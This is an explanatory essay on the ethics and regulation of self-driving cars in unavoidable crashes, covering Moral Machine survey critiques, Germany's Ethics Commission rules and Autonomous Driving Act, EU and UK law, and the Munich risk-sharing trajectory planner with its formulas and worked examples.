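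Some of these differences correlate with countries' economic and legal conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing those of high status, and people in countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed on red. Few people would want a car to copy the first preference. The second may just reflect how common jaywalking is in those countries, since people learn little about someone's character from something most people do.

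The 2.3 million participants found the website themselves rather than being sampled. Of those who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The team reweighted its American respondents to match the census on age, sex, income and education, and all the effects kept the same direction and order except the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting can't correct for other traits that make people want to play an online game about fatal crashes. Still, the strongest preferences appeared among men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious users alike, so a different mix of the same kinds of people would probably not reverse them.

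### An option to treat everyone alike

A user who thinks a car should ignore people's sex has no way to say so on the Moral Machine. She can ignore it in her own choices, and if millions of people did the same, the effect of sex on the results would be close to zero. But she must still choose who dies, and a slight preference for one sex adds up across millions of choices.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people still favour one group over another when they can choose equal treatment instead. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples built to resemble each population, and asked about one attribute at a time. Half had to say which group the car should kill, while the other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per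 cent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent chose it even for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

The two psychologists ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. In another of their surveys, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered who those people were.

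In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and his co-authors object that the first two answers mention killing and the third does not. They suggest that fewer people would have picked the third if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording on 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

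Awad's team also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after a session, one for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common choice for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course, all of which had shown weak effects in the cases. The midpoint was also the most common choice for status, although the cases had shown a clear preference for saving executives over homeless people. For species, numbers, age and legal crossing, most users chose a position away from the midpoint.

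The sliders are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, because each started at a position set by the user's earlier answers, and the user had just spent 13 cases choosing whom to kill. Even so, the two teams disagree less than they seem to. Both found that people want cars to save more lives and, when given the option, to ignore sex, fitness and status. The remaining disagreement is over age and jaywalking, where people's answers depend on how they are asked.

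The survey's answer, "treat them equally", is also ambiguous, because it could mean an equal risk of being hit or an equal risk of dying. By Goodall's figures, a 70-year-old hit by a car is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old hit at the same speed. A car that ignored age and hit both equally often would therefore kill more of the older people. To equalise the risk of death, it would have to detect age and keep further away from older people.

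### Small risks instead of certain deaths

In every Moral Machine case, the car has identified everyone correctly and the group it doesn't spare will certainly die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Others have since relaxed the assumption of certain death. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, had people program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

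A German survey replaced the unavoidable crash with a small risk of one. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of 1,807 people a yellow self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Each person saw one situation and could slide the yellow car sideways to any of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it became more likely the closer the car came to either road user. The middle position made a collision least likely.

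If people only wanted to avoid collisions, they would all have chosen the middle. Their average choice was the middle when each neighbouring car held one person, but when one car held more people, they moved away from it by about two positions for every extra passenger.

A little algebra shows what that choice involves. Say the yellow car is empty, with five people in the car on the left and one in the car on the right. In the middle, the probability of hitting either is p. Suppose that moving right by a distance d multiplies the probability of hitting the left car by e^(−kd) and that of hitting the right car by e^(kd), where k is a constant for how quickly the danger changes with distance. Expected deaths are then

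D = 5p·e^(−kd) + p·e^(kd)

which is lowest when e^(2kd) = 5, so that e^(kd) is about 2.24.

| | Middle | Position with fewest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting the car with five people | p | 0.45p |
| Probability of hitting the car with one person | p | 2.24p |
| Probability of any collision | 2p | 2.68p |
| Expected deaths | 6p | 4.47p |

Moving over cuts expected deaths by a quarter, but it causes a third more collisions and more than doubles the risk to the driver on the right, who bears that extra risk only because they are travelling alone. So an engineer who minimises collisions and one who minimises deaths will put the car in different places on an ordinary road. The survey's participants leaned towards minimising deaths. Whether they went as far as this calculation supports depends on k, which they could judge only roughly from bars on the screen.

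Participants moved the yellow car over by about the same amount when they imagined themselves inside it, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. A follow-up with about 100 of them confirmed that nearly all knew this. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may therefore be milder when the risks are small. That is possible, but their German survey asked where the car should drive, and nobody had to choose between buying a car that moves over and one that stays in the middle. Bonnefon's participants had also approved of sacrifice with themselves in the car, but their support dropped when they were asked about buying.

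The participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) reviews another survey, which found that people wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. This default is close to Davnall's rule, and a car can follow it without identifying anyone.

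### From a preference to a program

*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) describes the first step towards a program as turning the Moral Machine's cases into comparative costs. Suppose an engineer tries this with the preference for the young, which Germany's rules forbid her to use. A car will hit either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old, with a 10 per cent chance of killing the first and a 30 per cent chance of killing the second. Let the younger person's death count w times as much as the older person's. The expected harms are

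hit the younger person: 0.10w

hit the older person: 0.30

The car should spare the younger person only if w is greater than 3. The engineer can't learn from the Moral Machine whether it is. Its users chose between two certain deaths, so anyone with a w above 1 would have spared the younger person, and a user with a w of 1.1 made the same choice as a user with a w of 10. Nearly three-quarters of the choices favored the younger person, but if w is between 1 and 3, the car should still spare the older one.

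The Moral Machine varies several attributes at once, including the number of victims, so researchers could use its data to estimate how many older people users would sacrifice for one child. But the estimate would combine the views of people who care only about numbers with those of people who care only about age, and it might describe hardly any of them. Awad and colleagues present the results as a start to a public discussion and don't propose to program cars this way. They warn policymakers that there will be an outcry the first time a car sacrifices children. This is a good reason to know what the public thinks, but it doesn't establish how much weight a car should give each attribute.

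### Training software on human judgements

An engineer could also skip the weights and train software directly on people's judgements. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies also use to train chatbots. Their software is meant to take over from a car's normal planner when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

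The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. The software receives each scenario as 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each possible path. Human raters saw pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. From their choices, a second network, the reward model, learned to give every action a score R, using the formula

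P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The driving software is then trained on the scenarios to choose actions that earn a high reward. This model provides 70 per cent of the reward, and fixed safety rules provide the other 30 per cent.

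The formula infers how much better an action is from how many people prefer it, which is a weakness for ethics. If 99 raters in 100 think A is very slightly better than B, the formula gives a gap of 4.6 points. If 60 think A is enormously better and 40 think B is slightly better, the gap is only 0.4. Such scores are fine for predicting a vote, but a planner that weighed them against probabilities would be using the level of agreement as a measure of severity.

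Mbrice and colleagues tested their software against two rules. Under the utilitarian rule, the car should harm as few pedestrians as possible. Under what they call the Kantian rule, the car must always stay on course, so that it never uses one person to save others. Few Kantians would recognise this as Kant's ethics. The software learned the Kantian rule easily because the right answer was the same in all 200 scenarios, and the team treats that result only as a check that the training worked.

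Under the utilitarian rule, the software trained on human feedback chose the right action in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the human feedback and rewarded the software directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked active harm, and that the software had faithfully learned human ethics "as humans practice it".

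Their own results make this hard to believe. Swerving left was the right answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent. The trained software sometimes swerved right but never left. A dislike of swerving into people would apply to both sides, and it is hard to think of a moral view that would permit swerving to only one side. Self-sacrifice doesn't explain the errors well either, because the utilitarian rule counts only pedestrians, so an action that kills only the passenger is correct. The researchers also report that their reward model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the data, and this seems the likelier explanation.

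The team also used only two raters, both from a college population. It acknowledges that its finding is about those two people, and it kept no statistics on how consistently its graders had applied the rules. The 90.3 per cent isn't evidence that direct training produces better ethics, because the software was learning an answer the team had already chosen. The software also couldn't brake. It took over only when braking could not prevent the collision, but braking in lane would still have reduced the speed of the impact.

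## Germany's legal rule for unavoidable accidents

While the Moral Machine was collecting votes, Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. It first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the country's biggest motoring club, and several lawyers and philosophers. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, some of which are now German law.

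### The Commission's rules

Rule 5 requires makers to design cars so that dilemmas don't arise in the first place. For those that arise anyway, rules 7 and 9 lay down that:

- the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person;
- programmers must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution;
- nobody may offset victims against one another;
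- a general program that reduces the number of people injured may be justifiable;
- people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

It is hard to see how a car could reduce the number of injured people without offsetting victims, since it would have to hit one person where it would otherwise have hit two. The Commission's explanation starts from a judgment of 15 February 2006, in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power in the Aviation Security Act that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane before the hijackers could crash it into a crowd. The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable. The court held that a state that killed innocent passengers to save people on the ground would be treating the passengers as mere instruments, even if they would probably have died anyway.

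The Commission thinks a car's program differs from an order to shoot because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the program. If it lowers the risk equally for every road user, it was also in the victims' interest until someone could identify them. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

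In the next paragraph of its report, the Commission retracts much of this. It refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classes every killing by an automated car as a wrong. It then suggests an exception if several people are already in imminent danger, when it seems reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

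The vaccination argument also depends on a condition that roads may not meet. Suppose every dilemma sets one pedestrian against two, and that cars with no rule about numbers hit either side equally often. Each pedestrian in a dilemma then has a 1-in-2 risk of dying. If cars always hit the smaller group instead, a pedestrian's risk equals the share of her dilemmas in which she is alone.

| Risk of dying in a dilemma | Cars hit either side equally often | Cars hit the smaller group |
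|---|---|---|
| Average pedestrian | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedestrian who always walks with a friend | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian who always walks alone | 1/2 | 1 |

Saving the larger group lowers the average risk but doubles the risk for people who always walk alone. They can know this in advance, unlike people harmed by a vaccine. The Commission could reply that even they would be safer than they are among human drivers, because dilemmas are rare and the cars would prevent many other crashes. But the same reasoning would justify a car that always saved its passengers.

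Rule 8 gives a legal reason for keeping such decisions out of software. Under German criminal law, it is unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. In 1951, 16 years before Foot's tram, the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Such judgments are made afterwards about one person who acted in an emergency, whereas a programmer does not write software in an emergency. The Commission concludes that nobody can turn these judgments into general instructions written in advance.

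However, Rules 7 and 9 are themselves general instructions written beforehand. The Commission saw the difficulty with property. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut off a city's power. The Commission kept the rule because engineers can implement it and because it usually reduces harm the most.

### What the Act requires

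The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a law firm's note. Angela Merkel's cabinet sent parliament a bill in March 2021, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and the Autonomous Driving Act came into force that July. It inserted a new section 1e into the Road Traffic Act. Under paragraph 2, a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

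- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of the different legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, with the protection of human life having the highest priority;
- does not weight people further by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

Legal interests are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property. The paragraph contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the rule about people with no part in the risk.

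The clause on personal characteristics uses the German word *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, so it applies as soon as the car puts people at risk, even if it will probably hit nobody. This suits software that works with probabilities. The clause might even cover the ordinary choice of how much room to leave on either side, since moving away from one road user can endanger another. Courts would have to decide how small a risk counts.

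The same paragraph also affects everyday driving. Suppose the car can get past a stopped delivery van only by crossing a solid line. Because that would break a traffic rule, the car must first perform a fallback manoeuvre, which the Act calls entering a minimal-risk state. It then proposes a way round and sends data to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve the proposal. The car may not cross the line without that approval, however heavily its software weighs delay.

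### A dog or a parked car

When a dog runs into the road, a self-driving car may have to either hit it or swerve into an empty parked car. If swerving would endanger the passenger's life, the Act requires the car to hit the dog.

If swerving endangers nobody, the car has to take into account the importance of the dog and the parked car, but the Act doesn't rank them. The Commission held that highly developed animals can suffer, and that protecting them should take priority over preventing simple, calculable property damage. German civil law is less clear because it gives animals their own status but applies property rules to them. A manufacturer that followed the Commission would have a good defence, but one whose car hit the dog would not clearly have broken the Act.

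Swerving might also break the passenger's arm. The Commission's rule 7 puts preventing any personal injury before protecting animals and property, whereas the Act gives the highest priority only to life. A court would presumably still give the arm priority over the dog, since the car must take into account the importance of each interest and the Basic Law protects physical integrity.

### One pedestrian or two

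The Act has no rule on whether a car may hit one pedestrian to avoid hitting two. One argument for allowing it is that the Act requires the car to reduce harm, and that its ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't apply because being one of two people is not a personal characteristic. Opponents can cite the 2006 judgment. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on weighing lives against each other, and courts have to interpret ordinary statutes like the Act in line with the constitution.

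Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it plausible that the Act follows the Kantian view of the court and the Commission, but they want a clear statement. Christoph Lütge sat on the Commission, which wrote the ban on offsetting, yet even he has to infer whether the ban became law. They don't want companies to settle the question, because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so where ethics gives no clear answer. Until lawmakers act, each company settles it by default through the way it designs its cars' planner.

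The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair also wants lawmakers to decide, but he leans towards saving the larger group. In their book on the subject, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo argue that "we the people have to decide who to save". Kirchmair considers the hijacked plane a misleading model for road traffic. Shooting it down would mean deliberately killing identified people who were certain to die anyway, while a car that swerves usually only changes the probabilities of harm.

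This is right for most crashes. If the car has a 20 per cent chance of killing each person it hits, steering towards one pedestrian instead of two cuts the expected deaths from 0.4 to 0.2, and the lone pedestrian will probably live. But Kirchmair thinks the state's duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when the smaller group is almost certain to die. That situation is much closer to the plane case, so he needs another way to answer the court.

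His other argument resembles the Commission's comparison with vaccination. Everyone on the road faces a similar kind of risk, so lawmakers could ask what road users would choose if they didn't know which group they would be in. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. This meets the objection of the person who always walks alone only if she has to ignore that fact about herself. Rawls intended the veil to hide such facts, but the Commission's condition was that the program should lower each person's actual risk equally, which the veil doesn't ensure.

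For Europe as a whole, Kirchmair relies on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no express guarantee of dignity like Germany's. He cites a case about a Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used a gas that could incapacitate the terrorists but also kill the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This is an important difference, because a lone pedestrian gets no benefit from a car that steers towards her to save two other people.

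He is more convincing when he argues that lawmakers can't stay neutral by doing nothing. If they forbid counting lives, more people will die in some crashes, and they have to justify that too. If the car chooses at random between hitting one pedestrian and hitting two, and whoever it hits dies, it kills 1.5 people on average instead of one. If the law contains no rule, the manufacturer makes the choice. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, has himself suspected that people can treat one life as equal in value to many only while such decisions remain textbook examples.

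The case is easier when a car is sliding towards three people standing together and can steer so that it hits only one of them. All three are already in danger, so steering doesn't endanger anyone new. The Commission's tentative exception and the Act's requirement to reduce harm both favour steering.

The Act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may take into account that a pedestrian is crossing on red. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that breaking a traffic rule is comparable to age, sex or ethnicity. The Commission's examples all describe who a person is rather than what they did, so a car that spared the law-abiding pedestrian might well comply. Gerdes's proposal, under which the danger stays with whoever caused it, would then be lawful in Germany. But a car that often hit small children because they often break traffic rules would come close to weighting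 people by age.

### Passenger or pedestrian

The Commission gives an example close to the tunnel problem. Children are playing on a hillside road, and the car can drive towards them or go over the cliff. Millar thinks it paternalistic for the manufacturer to make this choice for the passenger, and the Commission thinks the same of the state. It therefore holds that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves and that protecting them does not automatically come second to protecting others.

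Rule 9, however, forbids people involved in creating a risk from sacrificing people who aren't. Someone riding in a car helps to create the risk, and a child beside the road presumably doesn't. The car on the hillside can save only the passenger or the children, and the rules forbid it to sacrifice the children without requiring it to sacrifice the passenger. The Commission doesn't resolve this conflict. It is also unclear whether a pedestrian who steps into traffic still counts as uninvolved.

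The Act left the conflict unresolved, but a federal ordinance of June 2022 settled part of it. The ordinance was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Under the ordinance, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives must not treat those people's protection as less important.

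In the tunnel calculation, this rules out any λ (the weight of the passenger's death relative to the child's) above 1, so a German car may not require more certainty that a child is in the road just to favour its passenger. The wording does not forbid a λ below 1, but a manufacturer has little reason to choose one because few people say they would buy a car that sacrifices them.

Parliament gave passengers more attention elsewhere in the Act. The government's bill defined the minimal-risk state as one intended to give the greatest possible safety to "other road users and third parties". The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which the Bundestag adopted on 20 May, replaced that definition with one that lists the vehicle's occupants first.

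### Checking what the car did

Before a car can get an operating permit, its manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that it meets the conditions in section 1e. The German government's bill also requires the car's keeper to store data from crashes and near misses, including position, speed and acceleration. The required data doesn't include the trajectories the planner rejected or the scores it gave them, which an investigator would need to find out whether the planner had given less weight to an old person.

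Learned software makes the check harder. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article by Hungarian researchers, warns that after a crash it is difficult to explain why a deep-learning system acted as it did. A network trained on human driving may, for instance, have learned to give children more room than adults. It is unclear whether such a system, in the Act's words, "provides for" weighting by personal characteristics. A company could test for such weighting in simulation by replacing an adult with a child in the same scene and comparing the car's trajectories.

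### Rules elsewhere

In 2026 the Bundestag's research service still described Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving. The European Union copied Germany's rules on dilemmas almost word for word in an August 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation bars weighing lives by personal characteristics and forbids makers to put lives inside the vehicle before lives outside it. It requires the car to minimise risks but has no rule for choosing between harming one person and harming two.

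The regulation adds that the car should take road users' vulnerability into account. This supports giving a cyclist extra room, but it fits awkwardly with the ban on considering personal characteristics. An old man is vulnerable because of his age, so a car that gives him more room for that reason is also considering a personal characteristic.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations. The one on dilemmas calls for principles for sharing out risk, rather than a list of whom to spare, because the group thought it might be hard for a car to switch from managing ordinary risk to solving a dilemma. The group also wanted the public involved in choosing those principles. Researchers in Munich later built a planner based on the recommendations.

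Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act has no rule for dilemmas. Comparing a car with a careful and competent driver can show that it should have braked sooner, but such drivers would disagree about whether to hit one pedestrian or two.

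Arizona, where Waymo carries passengers, doesn't address dilemmas either. Its 2021 law requires driverless cars to obey traffic law and, if the driving system fails, to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

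## The Munich planner that shares out risk

In 2020, experts advising the European Commission asked for principles for sharing out risk but wrote no formulas. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) provides formulas for doing so. Its planner estimates how much risk each trajectory imposes on each road user, and scores the trajectory partly on how fairly it spreads that risk. All three researchers worked at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

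In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) describes a case like Goodall's freeway example, with a truck on the car's left but a cyclist instead of a small car on its right. Moving away from the truck protects the passenger but endangers the cyclist, and a company that wants to please its customers has a reason to make the car do this. Hölzer warns that a fall in total crashes could hide such a shift of harm from people in vehicles to people outside them.

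### Estimating each road user's risk

The planner starts by sampling many trajectories, as most planners do. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user, with a bell curve around it for the uncertainty. The planner uses these curves and the outlines of the vehicles to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment of each trajectory.

It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. The main input is the change in speed that party A would undergo on hitting party B:

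Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car going 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. She is going 20 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

A second formula turns the change in speed into a harm H between 0 and 1:

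H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The coefficient c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The team estimated the coefficients from a US government crash database, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. H is the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury. The researchers chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, so a crash that would almost certainly kill or permanently disable someone scores close to 1 in either case. This makes the model less useful at high speeds, where braking might make a fatal crash survivable but hardly change H. The model ignores property damage, and it leaves out age and sex in line with Germany's rules.

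The planner multiplies p by H to get a risk for each moment, then takes the highest value along the trajectory as that road user's risk R. Adding up the moments would count the same collision repeatedly, because a collision that is likely now is also likely a tenth of a second later. The drawback of taking the highest value is that driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds counts as no worse than doing so for one.

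### Discarding trajectories

The planner next sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car physically can't drive, the second contains those that lead to a collision, and the third contains those whose risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The highest level contains the rest, which are valid. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectories. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed R_max and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind, however long the delay.

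For each valid trajectory, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and poor progress, then picks the trajectory with the lowest total. If no trajectory is valid, it considers only risk. The planner therefore uses the same risk formula for dilemmas as for ordinary traffic.

The team sets no value for R_max. It suggests today's human drivers as a first guide but expects the public to demand more of self-driving cars. A workable limit would have to be far below 0.001, because R is roughly the probability of a serious injury, and a car that made one overtaking manoeuvre a day right at that limit would seriously injure somebody about every three years.

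### The four principles

Four principles make up the risk cost. For n road users, including the car itself, they are:

- least total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n
- equal treatment: J_E = the average difference |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users
- protection of the worst-off: J_M = (the greatest H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility: J_R = the sum of r_i·R_i, where r_i is between 0 and 1 and measures how far road user i is responsible for the danger

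Geisslinger and colleagues combine them as

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The minus sign means that the risk of a responsible person counts for less.

Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The car can pass her fast with a wide gap or slowly with a narrow one. A real planner would also consider waiting behind her. The numbers in this example are invented, and the probabilities are much higher than a car should accept.

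| Road user | Fast and wide: p × H | Risk | Slow and close: p × H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.2% × 0.60 | 0.00120 | 1.0% × 0.30 | 0.00300 |
| Car's passenger | 0.3% × 0.10 | 0.00030 | 0.1% × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.3% × 0.10 | 0.00030 | 0.1% × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| **Average risk (J_B)** | | **0.00060** | | **0.00103** |
| **Average difference (J_E)** | | **0.00060** | | **0.00197** |
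| **Greatest harm** | **0.60** | | **0.30** | |

Minimising total risk favours the fast, wide trajectory. Protecting the worst-off favours the slow, close one, because the worst injury anyone could suffer is milder. Yet the cyclist is the person most at risk on either trajectory, and the slow one more than doubles her risk. This happens because the formula for protecting the worst-off is based only on how bad the worst harm would be, not how likely it is. A version that compared risks, as Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival, would choose the fast, wide trajectory.

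The researchers know that this term neglects probabilities, so they add the exponent γ to shrink it. With equal weights and nobody responsible for the danger, the car in the example passes the cyclist slowly and close at γ = 12, but fast and wide at γ = 13. In this case γ determines how the car treats the cyclist, though an engineer could easily mistake it for a merely technical setting.

Equal treatment causes a different problem, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose two road users each face a risk of 0.010 on one trajectory, while on another the second person's risk falls to 0.002 and the first's stays the same. Nobody is worse off on the second trajectory, but J_B + J_E is 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.014, against 0.010 + 0 = 0.010 on the first. If the two principles have equal weights and everything else is the same, the planner chooses the first trajectory, which puts the second person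 at greater risk without making anyone safer. The same happens with any number of road users when the trajectories differ only in the safest person's risk, unless w_E is less than half of w_B.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the criticism as being that the planner uses some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The Munich team would reply that it combines several principles because no single one is adequate. That is reasonable, since people's moral views also conflict, but whenever the planner's principles conflict, the weights assigned to them determine what the car does.

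### Responsibility and careless behaviour

A planner that protects pedestrians and cyclists well might encourage them to take less care, for example by walking out in front of a car they know will stop. The Munich team uses the responsibility term r partly to address this. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and if a collision would happen outside that area, the person who left it gets a higher r. A driver who runs into the back of another vehicle also bears responsibility. Every motor vehicle gets a small r for its mass alone, because cars and trucks create more danger than bicycles do.

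The harm model also ignores helmets, so a cyclist doesn't get more room by riding without one. But the responsibility term can deter only people who know about it and think of it at the kerb, which excludes small children. The team concedes that the car's information is limited and that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one running for his life. It also leaves open how large r should be for a given offence.

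The printed formula also has a slip, because it divides J_B by the number of road users, n, but not J_R. With three road users and an r of 0.5, the responsible person's risk counts +1/3 in J_B and −1/2 in J_R, so these two terms together would make the planner prefer trajectories that endanger her. The researchers say they want to prevent this, and dividing J_R by n as well would do so.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

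Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic scenes for testing driving software. Some scenarios reproduce real traffic, and researchers wrote others to be especially dangerous. The collection includes city streets, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. The team compared its ethical planner, which weighted the principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimises only its own car's risk and a standard planner that does not consider risk.

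Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Considering risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car with about the same risk or slightly more, and everyone else with significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, but their risk was still the highest because a crash injures them more. The team shows these differences in charts but doesn't give percentages.

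Some of the simulated trips ended in crashes, which allow a more direct test. The team thinks the crashes essentially confirm its results, but the total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They may be right, but the evidence that the planner lowers the risk it calculates is still stronger than the evidence that it hurts fewer people.

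Their results also cover only risk and harm, with no figures for delay or hard braking. A planner can lower everyone's risk just by driving more slowly, so without those figures readers can't tell whether passengers had a slower or rougher ride in exchange. Tolksdorf and colleagues complain that the Munich work doesn't establish whether the car meets any standard of travel efficiency.

The simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test, and its way of handling careless behaviour remains untested. The planner allowed for uncertainty only about where other road users would go, but on a real street it would also have to cope with false alarms and missed hazards. TUM (2023), the university's announcement, says that the testing had taken place only in simulation and that road tests would follow with a research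 car called EDGAR.

Basing the harm model on crash records introduces further errors. The American database samples crashes that the police recorded, so it probably omits a cyclist who rode home with bruises, and the model may overestimate the harm of slow collisions. American pickups may also injure people differently from the small cars common in European cities. The team noticed one bias, against front-seat passengers, and corrected for it by making the model treat left-side and right-side impacts alike.

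### Who sets the weights

The Munich team doesn't recommend any weights. It wants all road users to agree on the weights and on R_max, but it also calls user choice an important requirement, since countries and even individuals may want different settings. These two aims are hard to reconcile because, as in Millar's tunnel, the passenger's choice would also put other people at risk.

For his thesis, Geisslinger ran a survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find out which weights people prefer. Each question corresponds to an inequality between costs, and the answers narrow down the weights that fit. The results are closer to what an engineer needs than the Moral Machine's, because they measure preferences among the planner's own principles. But the average preference may still be unfair to the people who end up bearing more risk.

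### Rulebooks

Engineers can avoid many of the weights by ranking rules strictly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy did this. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed-limit rule could measure how long the car spends above the limit, and a rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy that passes into human bodies. The car can therefore compare outcomes even when all of them break the rule.

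A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule is ranked against every other, the car compares trajectories on the top rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie. For instance, avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of the opposite lane, so the car will cross a double solid line to miss an obstacle.

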